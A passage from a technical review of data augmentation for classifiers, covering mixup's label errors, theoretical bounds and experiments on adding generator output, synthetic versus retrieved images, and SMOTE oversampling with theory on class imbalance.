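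Text seems to be affected too. Mixup for text usually blends lists of features, which people can't read. In *inversedMixup* (2026), researchers converted the blends back into sentences and judged their labels by hand. They found widespread mismatches between sentences and labels, at every mixing ratio. Their definition of a mismatch includes collisions with a third class, but it also covers sentences that plainly belong to one of the two original classes and have a mixed label.

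Remedies either avoid the conflicting mixtures or correct their labels. Guo and co-authors trained an additional network to learn which mixing weights avoid conflicts. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes giving less weight to mixtures of distant points. Sohn and co-authors estimated how likely each class was to produce an input like the mixture, and used those estimates to relabel it. In the example on the line, this would change the middle point's label back to C. For text, using a language model to choose a single label for each reconstructed sentence reduced the harm and improved accuracy. Relabelling keeps the additional examples, but its benefit depends on how good the labelling model is.

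### Wrong labels without a collision

A mixed label can be wrong even where there is no third class. On the sheet of paper, for example, a mixed point can be labelled "75% dot" where every real example is a dot. Mixed labels are exactly right only if the true function is a straight line between the two examples.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, argue that such errors accumulate over long training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 passes through the data, without flips or crops. With mixup, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 passes and kept falling, though the training loss was still decreasing. Without mixup, test accuracy did not decline in this way. The fall started earlier with less data and much later with flips and crops.

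Their explanation uses a linear model with a squared loss. Gradient descent moves the parameters towards the best fit to the mixed labels, which is the correct solution plus an error caused by the wrong labels. Suppose a single parameter starts at 0, its correct value is 1, and the best fit to the mixed labels is 1.5. Training moves the parameter past 1 towards 1.5, so stopping early, near 1, would give a better model. If the wrong labels shifted the best fit to 0.5 instead, the error would fall throughout training, so wrong labels don't always make the model worse as training continues. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their regression analysis may not fully explain classification.

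The remedy is to stop mixing partway through training. Switching to plain training at a suitable point avoided the decline on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. Switching too early could lose the benefit of mixup, and switching too late left some of the damage. Label errors may also partly explain why the clean finish used by He and co-authors improves accuracy after mixup. They can't explain every such decline, since long training with AutoAugment, which doesn't mix labels, also lowered accuracy.

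The errors can also be too small to matter. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with two possible inputs, −1 and 1, where the positive label has probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 respectively. Plain training of a logistic model recovers both probabilities exactly, and the paper proves that mixup doesn't. Working through the example with α = 1 gives a probability of 74.8% for input 1, instead of 75%.

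### Mixed labels as regularisation

The usual defence of mixup is that training on its labels, though they are often wrong, usefully restrains the model. Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, show that mixup is equivalent to plain training on transformed data with random perturbations. These perturbations smooth the labels, which discourages extreme confidence, and limit how quickly the model's output can change as the input changes. *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (2020) proves that adding a mixed example lowers the expected error of a linear model with a penalty on its parameters, provided the training set is large enough.

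This restraint helps most when a model would otherwise memorise wrong labels. Zhang and co-authors replaced half of CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones. After 200 passes through the training data, ordinary training gave a test error of 44.6%, while mixup with α = 32 gave 12.7%. The same α made Chidambaram and co-authors' network misclassify one of three points, so whether a given α helps or harms depends on the data.

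A model that is already too simple has less to gain. On recordings of spoken commands, mixup with α = 0.2 lowered the test error of VGG-11, a larger network, from 4.6% to 3.4%, but raised the error of LeNet, a small one, from 10.3% to 11.3%.

Mixup can also improve the decision boundary. Chidambaram and colleagues found that a network trained with mixup on two interlocking half-moons of points learned a boundary that followed the curves, while a network trained without it separated the classes almost entirely by horizontal position. But they also prove that for linear classifiers on random data with far more features than examples, training with or without mixup almost always gives the same classifier.

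### Uneven effects of mixing

Like cropping, mixup affects some classes more than others. In Kirichenko and co-authors' experiments on CIFAR-100, mixup could increase confusion between related classes. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) proposes choosing the mixing method least biased towards particular classes.

*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures the problem by how much augmentation widens the gap between the most and least accurate classes. Its training method, framed as a two-player game, reduced this widening in tests on five datasets. But the gap is an incomplete measure because it also shrinks when the most accurate class gets less accurate.

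Models that learn new classes in stages tend to forget the old ones, so a common precaution is to keep some old examples and train on them again. According to *GradMix* (2025), adding mixup to this procedure worsens forgetting at any step where the mixed example's gradient has a smaller inner product with the old classes' gradient than the original example's gradient does. To a first approximation, one training step lowers the loss on the old classes by the learning rate times this inner product. With a learning rate of 0.1, an inner product of 2 lowers that loss by 0.2. If mixing reduces the inner product to 0.5, the loss falls by only 0.05, and if mixing makes it −1, the loss rises by 0.1. A training program can calculate this for each pair of examples and choose which pairs to mix.

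## Imperfect generators and how much of their output to add

Flips, crops and mixup produce variations on the training images, while a generator can produce any number of new ones. But generated images never have exactly the same distribution as real ones. Some have the wrong label, and the generator may leave out whole kinds of real image. Whoever trains the classifier has to decide whether the extra examples will help more than these faults hurt, and how many to add.

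### A bound with five terms

Zheng and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between a classifier's error on its augmented training set and its risk under P. A poor classifier can still have a small gap if both numbers are high, so Kua and Song extended the result to the excess risk.

Suppose we train a generator on n real examples and add αn examples drawn from its distribution G, and the loss lies between 0 and M. With high probability, the excess risk under P is at most the sum of five terms. The formulas omit constants and factors that depend only on the chosen probability.

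| Term | Formula | As α grows |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | 2α/(1+α) · M · d_TV(P, G) | Rises towards 2M · d_TV(P, G) |
| Sample size | M/√((1+α)n) | Falls |
| Stability | β · (√(αn) + ln n + α ln(αn))/(1+α) | Falls if β shrinks fast enough |
| Dependence | M · T · ln n/(1+α) | Falls unless T rises faster |
| Training error | Average loss on the augmented set | Can go either way |

Here β is the stability of the training method, meaning the most that replacing one training example can change the trained classifier's loss on any input. T is the corresponding quantity for the generator, meaning the most that replacing one real example can change the distribution of the whole batch of generated examples, measured in total variation distance.

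The proof bounds how far the trained classifier's risk can exceed that of the best classifier in its class. It splits this difference into three gaps: the trained classifier's risk minus its training error, its training error minus the best classifier's, and the best classifier's training error minus its risk. The theorem of Zheng and colleagues bounds the first and third gaps. Each bound contributes α/(1+α) · M · d_TV(P, G), so the discrepancy term has a factor of 2. The second gap is at most the trained classifier's training error, because the loss is never negative.

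The dependence term accounts for the fact that the generated examples aren't independent of the real ones. If a generator has memorised its n training images and returns one at random each time, replacing one real image changes a batch of n draws only if the generator draws that image at least once. The probability of this is about 63%, so T is about 0.63. With n = 45,000 and α = 1, the dependence term is about 3.4M, or 3.4 times the largest possible loss.

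### How close the generator has to be

A simplified version of the bound keeps only the discrepancy and sample-size terms. If the omitted constants are 1, adding generated examples lowers the sum of these two terms when

2α/(1+α) · d_TV(P, G) < (1/√n) · (1 − 1/√(1+α)).

The right-hand side is always below 1/√n, which is about 0.0045 for 50,000 images. With one generated image per real one, the distance has to be below 0.0013, and even with unlimited generated images it has to be below 0.0022. This is very strict. If 1% of the generated images have a wrong label and practically no real ones do, the wrong labels alone make the distance about 0.01.

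Zheng and colleagues compared the rates at which the terms shrink. For a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained against a second network that classifies images as real or generated, they used a known bound on the distance that shrinks as (ln n/n)^¼. For 50,000 images this is about 0.12, again ignoring constants. They concluded that a GAN can't be expected to help much when real data is plentiful, and may do harm. They argued that it could still improve the guarantee by a constant factor when data is scarce.

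Kua and Song estimated how far their own generators' output was from the real data. The total variation distance is at least as large as the difference between a classifier's error on real images and its error on generated ones, so they took the largest difference among 36 classifiers as an estimated lower bound on the distance. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.03, 0.06 and 0.10 for their three better generators and 0.77 for the worst. All four values are far above 0.0045, yet adding images from the three better generators often raised accuracy by several points.

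The simplified condition can fail this badly because it compares two upper bounds rather than the actual errors. It also ignores the other three terms, and nobody has measured the stability and dependence terms for these networks. If the loss is the error rate, replacing one training image can flip a prediction, so the only safe value for β is 1. With 45,000 real images and as many generated ones, the stability term is then over 100, although an error rate can't exceed 1. The full bound is therefore useful for seeing which factors raise or lower it, but not for estimating the error.

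### What a generator can add to its own training data

The data processing inequality implies that a generator's output can't contain more information about the world than the data the generator learned from. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) applies this to image generators. A generator that learns only from the classifier's training set may therefore seem unable to help at all.

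In simple models, adding generated data doesn't correct errors in the original sample. Suppose someone measures 100 plants to estimate the average height of a species, and by chance the sample average is 1 cm too high. A bell curve fitted to these measurements has the same average. A million heights drawn from that curve will also be 1 cm too high on average, so adding them to the sample doesn't correct the estimate.

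In a simulation by Zheng and colleagues, the classifier's parameters are an average over the training points, and the generator fits a normal distribution to each class. With 10 real points and 100 features, adding generated points greatly reduced the gap between training error and test error. But the generated points centre on the average the classifier had already computed (exactly so if the classes are equally common), so on average they can't bring its parameters closer to their true values.

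A deep network is different because it doesn't learn everything it could from its training set. An image generator also has built-in assumptions about what images look like, which the classifier may lack. Kua and Song acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the benefit of repeating the training data from the benefit of the generator's assumptions.

### Four generators and four classifiers

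Their experiment used four generators:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into short codes and creates new images by decoding random codes. Its images were much blurrier than the others'.
- A denoising diffusion model (DDPM) starts from random noise and removes it step by step.
- A score-based model (VP-SDE) does the same in continuous time.
- Flow matching learns a velocity at which to move noise towards an image.

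The classifiers were ResNet-18, a small vision transformer (ViT), Swin-T and a small ConvNeXt-V2. No generator or classifier started from pretrained weights. The six datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and two medical ones, DermaMNIST (skin lesions) and BloodMNIST (blood cells). Every classifier already used random crops and flips, except on MNIST. Kua and Song averaged each result over three training runs but trained each generator only once per dataset and amount of real data.

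The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, before and after adding eight score-based images for every real one.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | DermaMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 82.5 → 91.9 | 41.9 → 66.4 | 92.5 → 93.6 | 99.2 → 99.0 | 74.1 → 72.8 |
| ViT | 85.4 → 92.7 | 58.7 → 72.0 | 93.7 → 94.1 | 99.0 → 99.2 | 77.6 → 75.7 |
| Swin-T | 87.7 → 93.1 | 58.7 → 71.7 | 92.9 → 93.9 | 99.2 → 99.0 | 77.3 → 75.4 |
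| ResNet-18 | 94.9 → 94.4 | 76.7 → 76.3 | 95.1 → 94.6 | 99.6 → 99.1 | 78.4 → 82.8 |

On BloodMNIST, the same generator raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt-V2 by 1.1 points, Swin-T by 0.7 and ViT by 0.5, and ResNet-18 gained the least on average. The DermaMNIST results are hard to interpret. Two thirds of the real images in DermaMNIST belong to one class, but every generator supplied equal numbers from each class, so the added images also changed the class proportions. Accuracy also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 1.8 points.

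Adding one VAE image per real image changed the accuracy of ViT, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-V2 on CIFAR-10 by less than 0.1 points, while the better generators raised it by 2.6 to 4.4 points. The VAE images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 points on CIFAR-100.

However, image quality did not reliably predict how useful the generated images were for training. A common measure of quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the features a pretrained network finds in real and generated images, and a lower score is better. On MNIST, the VAE had an FID of 20.9 and the diffusion model 5.0. But the estimated lower bound on the total variation distance was 0.03 for the VAE and 0.13 for the diffusion model, which suggests that some of the diffusion model's sharper digits had the wrong label. With one generated image per real one, ResNet-18 reached 99.64% accuracy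 using VAE images and 99.25% using diffusion images.

Generators with a higher estimated lower bound tended to help less on five of the six datasets. Part of this relationship may be an artefact, because Kua and Song used some of the same test errors to calculate both the bound and the gain.

### Classifiers that are already accurate

ResNet-18 was the most accurate classifier without generated images, and on the two CIFAR datasets it gained the least from them. Kua and Song explain that adding data can't lower a classifier's risk by more than its excess risk, which is the gap between its risk and that of the best classifier in its class. ResNet-18 had an error of 5.2% on CIFAR-10, so it could gain at most 5.2 points, while ConvNeXt-V2 could in principle gain 17.5.

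This limit can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-18 did improve with a better generator. Zheng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with up to a million images from each of three generators: an early GAN called cDCGAN, a much better one called StyleGAN2-ADA, and the diffusion model EDM. The table shows ResNet-18's test accuracy in per cent.

| Generator | Crops and flips | No added images | 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 million |
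|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDCGAN | No | 85.8 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 86.5 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | No | 85.8 | 90.2 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| EDM | No | 85.8 | 92.8 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| cDCGAN | Yes | 94.4 | 93.9 | 93.4 | 92.6 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | Yes | 94.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 | 94.1 |
| EDM | Yes | 94.4 | 96.2 | 96.7 | 97.5 |

The network overfitted when trained without crops and flips, and even the poor GAN helped. Once crops and flips were added, only the diffusion model raised accuracy by more than half a point. Kua and Song's diffusion model had an FID of 11.0 on CIFAR-10, worse than the roughly 3.2 they cite for a well-tuned one, so their finding that accurate classifiers gain little may apply mainly to mediocre generators.

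### The same number of training steps

In both experiments, some of the gain from adding generated images may come from longer training. A classifier that makes a fixed number of passes through its training set takes more training steps when the set is larger. With eight generated images per real one, it takes nine times as many steps as a classifier trained on the real images alone.

Kua and Song controlled for this by adding transformed real images instead of generated ones, in equal numbers and with the same training recipe. They transformed colour images with RandAugment, followed by a crop and a flip. They report that adding the transformed images reached most of the largest gains.

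With one image added for each real one, ConvNeXt-V2 gained 3.3 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 from transformed images and 4.4 from the best generator. For Swin-T on CIFAR-100, the gains were 2.8 and 5.8. ResNet-18 gained 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100 from transformed images, while every generator lowered its accuracy on both. Transforming images also doesn't require training a generator.

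Their results with less real data allow an even more direct comparison. The training set starts with 9,000 real CIFAR-10 images and is doubled in three ways, all with the same number of training steps. The generated images come from the score-based model, which did best of the four and was trained only on those 9,000 images.

| Classifier | 9,000 real images | Plus 9,000 transformed | Plus 9,000 generated | Plus 9,000 more real |
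|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 61.0% | 66.9% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Swin-T | 68.6% | 71.5% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| ViT | 69.7% | 72.5% | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 84.2% | 87.3% | 86.3% | 90.2% |

ConvNeXt-V2 gained as much from the generated images as from new real ones. ResNet-18 gained only a third as much, and did better with transformed images than with generated ones. Longer training or a larger share of generated images could change this comparison.

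A generator can help less when real data is scarce, because it also has less to learn from. In Kua and Song's experiments on CIFAR-100, adding one image from a score-based generator for each real image raised ConvNeXt-V2's accuracy by 9.5 points with all the real data, but by 2.4 points with a fifth of it. With the smaller dataset, the estimated lower bound on the generator's distance from the real data rose from 0.08 to 0.31. Kua and Song also reduced the generator's training in proportion to the data, which probably contributed to the difference.

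### The best synthetic share

When Zheng and colleagues used cDCGAN without crops or flips, accuracy rose and then fell as they added more generated images. In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of this pattern, in which test error falls and then rises as the synthetic share grows.

The plant example shows why there can be a best share, if the generator learned from other data and its error is therefore independent of the sample's. Suppose individual heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the average of 100 plants has a typical error of 1 cm. An unlimited supply of generated plants is b cm too tall on average. If the estimate gives the generated average a weight of λ and the real average 1 − λ, its expected squared error is

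(1 − λ)² + λ²b².

The best weight is λ = 1/(1 + b²).

| Generator's error | Best weight for generated plants | Squared error at best weight | Squared error, generated plants only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm | 80% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 cm | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 cm | 20% | 0.80 | 4.00 |

The squared error without generated plants is 1, so even the worst of these generators helps if its weight is small enough. The best weight also depends on how much real data there is. For a generator with an error of 1 cm, it falls from 50% with 100 real plants to 9% with 1,000.

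Shidani and colleagues measure the generator's error by the Wasserstein distance. A coupling of P and G pairs examples from the two distributions in such a way that each side of the pairs keeps its own distribution. The distance they use is the smallest root-mean-square distance that any coupling achieves:

W₂(P, G) = inf √E[d(x, x′)²], over all couplings of x from P and x′ from G.

If all points under P lie at 5.0 cm on a sheet of paper and all points under G at 5.1 cm, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.1 cm. If G instead leaves half the points at 5.0 cm and moves the other half by 2 cm, the total variation distance falls to 0.5 and the Wasserstein distance rises to 1.4 cm. The Wasserstein distance therefore suits generators whose images are all slightly wrong, provided that small changes to an input have little effect on the model's output,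 as Shidani and colleagues assume.

Their bound is for a model that minimises (1 − λ) times its average loss on n real examples plus λ times its expected loss under G. Leaving out constants, the excess risk is on average at most

λW₂² + (1 − λ) · [R*/λ + W₂² + (1 − λ)/(λn)]^(1/(k+1)),

where R* is the lowest attainable risk and k is roughly the number of directions in which the data really vary. The first term rises with λ and the second falls, so their sum can be lowest somewhere in between. If W₂ is zero, the best λ is 1, meaning as much synthetic data as possible.

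The bound is a weak guarantee for images. With k = 20, the quantity in brackets must shrink by a factor of about two million to halve its contribution. The theory also assumes an infinite supply of synthetic data. Shidani and colleagues found that applying the usual method to finite samples gives a bound so loose that its minimum lies at either no synthetic data or an unlimited amount.

A formula derived for kernel regression, a classical method of fitting smooth functions, gives the best number of synthetic examples to add. This number grows more slowly than the number of real examples. In a typical case, when there is ten times as much real data, the best amount of synthetic data is only about six times as large. It is also larger when the labels are noisier and smaller when the generator is less accurate.

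In the main test, a network learned to outline lesions in brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. It trained on 100 scans, about 4,500 image slices, with between 0.25 and 8 synthetic slices per real one. Adding real data steadily lowered the validation loss, while adding synthetic data lowered it until there were about two synthetic slices per real one and then raised it. The researchers also made worse synthetic slices by stopping the diffusion model before it had removed all the noise. With these slices, the U-shaped loss curve became sharper and the best ratio fell, as the theory predicts.

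Shidani and colleagues also tried to calculate the best ratio beforehand, which would save most of the 222 hours of processor time that the full set of training runs took. Their formula gave 1.96 with the original pixel values, close to the observed 2, but 0.12 after they rescaled the same images to a variance of 1, a routine step that doesn't change the images' content. They list this discrepancy as a limitation. Until someone resolves it, the match with the observed ratio is not evidence that the formula works, and trying several ratios on held-out data remains safer.

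On CIFAR-10, a small network was trained on as few as 500 real images. Adding more synthetic images from the best generator kept raising accuracy throughout the range tested. Images from the worse generators brought diminishing returns or lowered accuracy. The benefit also differed between classes.

In both tests, the generator had learned from real images that the classifier never received. For the brain scans, these images were the rest of a large clinical collection from the same source. Any gain therefore draws on information from those images, as in the plant example, and doesn't show what a hospital with only 100 scans could achieve by training a generator on them.

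### Generators pretrained on other images

Text-to-image generators take this much further because they have learned from up to billions of pictures. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) reported that adding samples from one to ImageNet's training set significantly raised classification accuracy. According to Kua and Song, the size of such gains depends on the classifier's design.

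Geng and colleagues asked whether the generator contributes anything beyond access to its training images. Earlier researchers had compared synthetic images made for a particular task with general collections of real ones, so part of the synthetic images' advantage could have come from their relevance to the task. The fairer comparison is with relevant real images from the generator's training data.

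They could make this comparison with Stable Diffusion 1.5 because its training collection, LAION-2B, which holds two billion captioned images, was public. For each class, they either generated images from captions written by a language model or retrieved real ones. They retrieved images whose captions contained the class name, or images that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, rated as similar to it. From both the generated and the retrieved images, they kept the 30% that best matched the class name, and they removed copies of test images from the retrieved set. They then trained a CLIP image network further on either the generated or the retrieved images and tested it on five recognition tasks.

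Retrieved images matched or beat the same number of synthetic ones on every task. The gap was widest for recognising types of aircraft. The table shows accuracy after fitting a new last layer to the benchmark's real training images.

| Additional training images | Accuracy on aircraft |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 synthetic | 68.7% |
| 250,000 synthetic | 70.7% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

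It took 500,000 synthetic images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding synthetic images to the full retrieved set lowered accuracy. On ImageNet, training on synthetic images sometimes made the network worse at naming objects without a new last layer, while training on retrieved images made it better.

Many of the synthetic aircraft had the wrong number of engines or wheels. Geng and colleagues tested whether such errors mattered more than blur and other rendering flaws by adding noise to the retrieved photographs and having Stable Diffusion remove it. The resulting images kept most of the original content but acquired the generator's rendering flaws. For aircraft, both content errors and rendering flaws mattered. Any amount of this treatment lowered accuracy, but even heavily treated photographs were better training data than fully synthetic images.

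This experiment doesn't directly refute the gains on ImageNet, because Geng and colleagues adapted a pretrained network instead of adding images to ImageNet's full training set. A 2023 comparison by Burg, Wenzel and colleagues, which Geng and colleagues summarise, is a closer test. Adding retrieved images worked better than adding generated ones when only part of ImageNet was used, and equally well with the full training set. The gains from synthetic images can therefore be real, but they don't show that the generator adds anything beyond what is in its training collection.

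Both comparisons used early versions of Stable Diffusion, and image generators have improved since. Kua and Song still cited these two studies for the point in November 2026. Retrieval also requires access to the collection, which the owner of a commercial generator may keep secret and a hospital may have to protect. A general collection may also contain few relevant images. Geng and colleagues cite a study in which researchers adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images, and a classifier trained on its output outperformed one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION.

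## Synthetic examples for a rare class

Fraudulent payments, faulty parts and most diseases are rare, so a training set for detecting them contains few examples of the rare class. A common remedy is oversampling, which adds examples of that class only. This changes the class proportions as well as the size of the training set, and in simple cases we can calculate exactly where this moves the decision boundary.

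### How SMOTE makes an example

The standard method for tables of data is SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, introduced by Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002) in *SMOTE*. It has four steps:

1. Take an example x from the rare class.
2. Find its nearest neighbours within the rare class, usually five.
3. Pick one of these neighbours, x′, at random.
4. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1, and add the point x + λ(x′ − x) to the training set as a member of the rare class.

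Suppose one sepsis patient is 60 years old with a temperature of 38.0 °C, and a neighbour is 70 with 39.0 °C. With λ = 0.3, the synthetic patient is 63 with 38.3 °C. Unlike mixup, SMOTE interpolates within one class, so it doesn't need to blend labels.

The alternative to SMOTE at the time was to duplicate rare examples. On mammography data, Chawla and colleagues found that heavy duplication produced much larger decision trees than SMOTE did, and that these trees recognised fewer of the rare cases. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 34,000 works had cited Chawla and colleagues' paper by November 2026.

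SMOTE assumes that the space between two neighbouring rare examples also belongs to the rare class. Even where that holds, the new points don't have quite the right distribution. If x and x′ were unrelated members of the class, each feature's variance among the new points would be only two thirds of its real value. Neighbours are usually closer together than unrelated members, which reduces the distortion but also makes the new points more like copies. Intharah and colleagues cite a proof that SMOTE with its default setting tends towards copying the original examples as the number of originals grows.

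### Where the boundary goes

Suppose a single measurement is used to tell two classes apart. It is normally distributed with variance 1 in each class, with mean 0 in the common class and mean 2 in the rare class. The training set has 900 common examples and 100 rare ones.

Ignoring sampling noise, the boundary that makes the fewest training errors lies where the two classes are equally dense. For N₀ common and N₁ rare examples, that is at

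1 + ½ ln(N₀/N₁),

which is 2.10 here. Everything above it counts as rare. If we add 800 perfect synthetic examples, drawn from the true rare distribution, the logarithm becomes zero and the boundary moves to 1.

Now suppose the generator is faulty and centres its 800 examples on 1 instead of 2. The new boundary is the solution of

900 = 100·exp(2x − 2) + 800·exp(x − ½),

which is about 0.57.

| Training set | Boundary | Common examples misclassified | Rare examples missed | Error averaged over classes | Error at 9 to 1 |
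|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.10 | 1.8% | 53.9% | 27.9% | 7.0% |
| With 800 perfect examples | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| With 800 faulty examples | 0.57 | 28.4% | 7.6% | 18.0% | 26.3% |

If both classes count equally, even the faulty generator helps a great deal. If the classes appear at the original ratio when the model is used and every mistake counts the same, perfect augmentation more than doubles the error. The model then does worse than a rule that never predicts the rare class, which is wrong 10% of the time.

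So whether augmentation helped depends on the criterion. Averaging over the classes treats them as equally common in the target distribution. It is also the right criterion at a ratio of 9 to 1 if missing a rare case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it were only three times as bad, the best boundary would be at 1.55, and full balancing would move the boundary too far.

Ordinary accuracy is often a poor measure when one class is rare. A decision tree trained on the mammography data was right about 97% of the time, but Intharah and colleagues note that never predicting the rare class would have been right 97.68% of the time.

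### Imbalance and mismatch as two biases

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning*, work out a general theory for the balanced risk R(θ), which is the average of the expected losses on the two classes. Let π₀ be the common class's share of the augmented training set and π̃ the synthetic examples' share. The risk that training minimises is then

R̃(θ) = R(θ) + (π₀ − ½)·φ(θ) + π̃·ψ(θ).

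Here φ(θ) is the expected loss on the common class minus that on the rare class, and ψ(θ) is the expected loss on synthetic examples minus that on real rare ones. The second term on the right comes from the class imbalance, and the third from the generator's errors. Adding synthetic examples shrinks the second term until the class counts are equal, but gives more weight to the third.

At the best parameters θ*, the gradient of R is zero, so the gradient of R̃ there consists only of the other two terms:

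b = (π₀ − ½)·∇φ(θ*) + π̃·∇ψ(θ*).

Ma and Zhang call b the bias vector. If it isn't zero, training moves the parameters away from θ*. In large samples, the balanced excess risk is the sum of a part proportional to the squared length of b, a part proportional to 1/n, and a random term that combines the two. Here n counts all training examples, real and synthetic. More data therefore can't bring the excess risk to zero unless b also goes to zero.

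If the criterion gives the common class a weight ρ other than ½, the same formulas hold with ρ in place of ½. With n₀ common and n₁ rare examples, adding (1 − ρ)n₀/ρ − n₁ synthetic rare examples makes the class proportions match the criterion. For ρ = 0.9, n₀ = 900 and n₁ = 100, this number is zero, as in the table.

### Local symmetry

Imbalance does no systematic harm if ∇φ(θ*) is zero, a condition Ma and Zhang call local symmetry. The first term of b then vanishes whatever the class counts, so synthetic examples can only add bias. They can't improve the rate at which the excess risk shrinks as data accumulate, and a faulty generator can increase the risk.

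For example, suppose the inputs x have mean 1 and label 1 in the rare class, and mean −1 and label −1 in the common class, with variance 1 in both. A model predicts the label as θx and is trained with squared loss. The expected loss is (θ − 1)² + θ² for either class, so the best θ is ½ at any class ratio, and a common example is as useful for fitting θ as a rare one.

In a simulation of this kind with 20 features, Ma and Zhang used 100 rare and 2,000 common examples and added up to four times the number of synthetic examples needed for balance. Synthetic examples from the true distribution lowered the excess risk, but those from SMOTE or a fitted normal distribution didn't, and usually raised it. A fourth generator used the true noise distribution and estimated only the rare class's mean from the 100 rare examples, but it didn't help either. That estimate is typically off by 0.1 per feature.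 By symmetry, the common examples also carry information about the rare class's mean, and all 2,100 real examples together can locate it to within about 0.02. So adding thousands of points centred on the less accurate estimate makes the model worse.

But the symmetry fails if the model can also learn a constant, as most software allows by default, and predicts θx + c. Then φ becomes 4c(1 − θ), whose gradient in c is 2 at the best parameters, so imbalance shifts the constant. Ma and Zhang also constructed a logistic example in which the biases cancel, with similar results, but they had to choose its input distribution specially. When local symmetry holds, even severe imbalance need not be a problem, though exact symmetry is probably uncommon in practice.

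### Local asymmetry and errors that cancel

If ∇φ(θ*) isn't zero, the regime is locally asymmetric, and synthetic examples can help. Equal class counts make b zero if the generator is perfect, but otherwise they remove only the imbalance term. A different number of synthetic examples may then be better, because some remaining imbalance can offset the generator's error.

In the boundary example, the faulty generator put too many points near the boundary and pushed it too far left. Adding 485 of its examples instead of 800 would leave some imbalance between the classes, which would push the boundary back to the right, to exactly 1.

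An example by Ma and Zhang needs the opposite correction. The common class is centred on 0 with the label 0, the rare class is centred on 1 with the label 1, and the generator again lies halfway between them. The model predicts θx with a squared loss, and θ = ⅓ minimises the balanced risk. At that value, the average force on θ is ⅔ downwards from each common example, ⅔ upwards from each real rare example, and only ⅙ upwards from each synthetic example. With 900 common and 100 rare examples, balancing these forces takes 3,200 synthetic examples. Training gives θ = 0.09 with no synthetic examples and θ = 0.24 with 800.

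Both results follow from one formula. If ∇ψ(θ*) equals s times ∇φ(θ*), then b is zero when the number of synthetic examples is

(n₀ − n₁)/(1 − 2s).

In Ma and Zhang's example s is ⅜, which gives four times the number needed for equal counts. In the boundary example s is −0.32, which gives about 0.6 times that number. Both generators place the rare class halfway to the common one, but the first needs more examples than equal counts would require and the second needs fewer. A visible fault in the generator therefore isn't enough by itself to determine whether to add more or fewer examples.

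Cancellation also requires the two gradients to lie along the same line, which they always do when the model has a single parameter. With more parameters they may not, because the generator may distort something unrelated to the imbalance. For example, if it gives every synthetic patient a slightly high heart rate, the model learns a false link between heart rate and disease, and no number of synthetic patients can both balance the classes and remove that error.

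Ma and Zhang prove that, with close enough alignment between the gradients and the right number of synthetic examples, the excess risk shrinks as 1/n₀, as though the rare class were plentiful. If synthetic examples are added only until the class counts are equal, it shrinks only as fast as the squared length of ∇ψ(θ*). The alignment must be close; if that length is 0.1 and there are 10,000 common examples, the angle between the gradients can be at most about 6 degrees, ignoring constants. When the generator's error never disappears, the right number of synthetic examples can still bring the excess risk to zero under a similar condition, while equal counts leave a permanent error.

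The theory assumes that the number of features stays fixed as the amount of data grows. It also assumes that the synthetic examples are independent of the real ones, which is false when the generator was trained on the same rare examples. Ma and Zhang suggest training the generator on one part of the rare data and the classifier on the other.

### Choosing the number by validation

Nobody knows s or the angle in practice, so Ma and Zhang recommend tuning the number of synthetic examples. Their procedure, Validation-Tuned Synthetic Size (VTSS), tries a range of numbers around the one that gives equal counts, trains a model for each, and keeps the number with the lowest balanced loss on validation data.

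In the symmetric simulation, VTSS usually chose almost no synthetic examples, and often none, as it should. But its validation set had 2,000 examples of each class, while the training set had only 100 rare ones. Someone with 2,000 real rare examples would do better to train on most of them. In another simulation, with 200 rare and 4,000 common examples, adding enough synthetic examples to balance the classes was often close to the best choice for SMOTE with logistic regression, but VTSS had a lower average loss than any single fixed number of them.

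Ma and Zhang tested SMOTE, two of its variants, and a method that adds noise to real examples of the rare class. They tested on real data from 50,857 adult admissions in MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records. They predicted death in hospital, sepsis and septic shock using averages of ten measurements, such as heart rate and lactate, over the first 120 hours.

| Outcome | Rare examples | Common per rare example | Excess risk without augmentation, logistic regression | Excess risk without augmentation, support vector machine |
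|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 5,789 | 7.8 | 0.383 | 0.146 |
| Sepsis | 4,084 | 11.5 | 0.572 | 0.214 |
| Septic shock | 2,585 | 18.7 | 0.779 | 0.248 |

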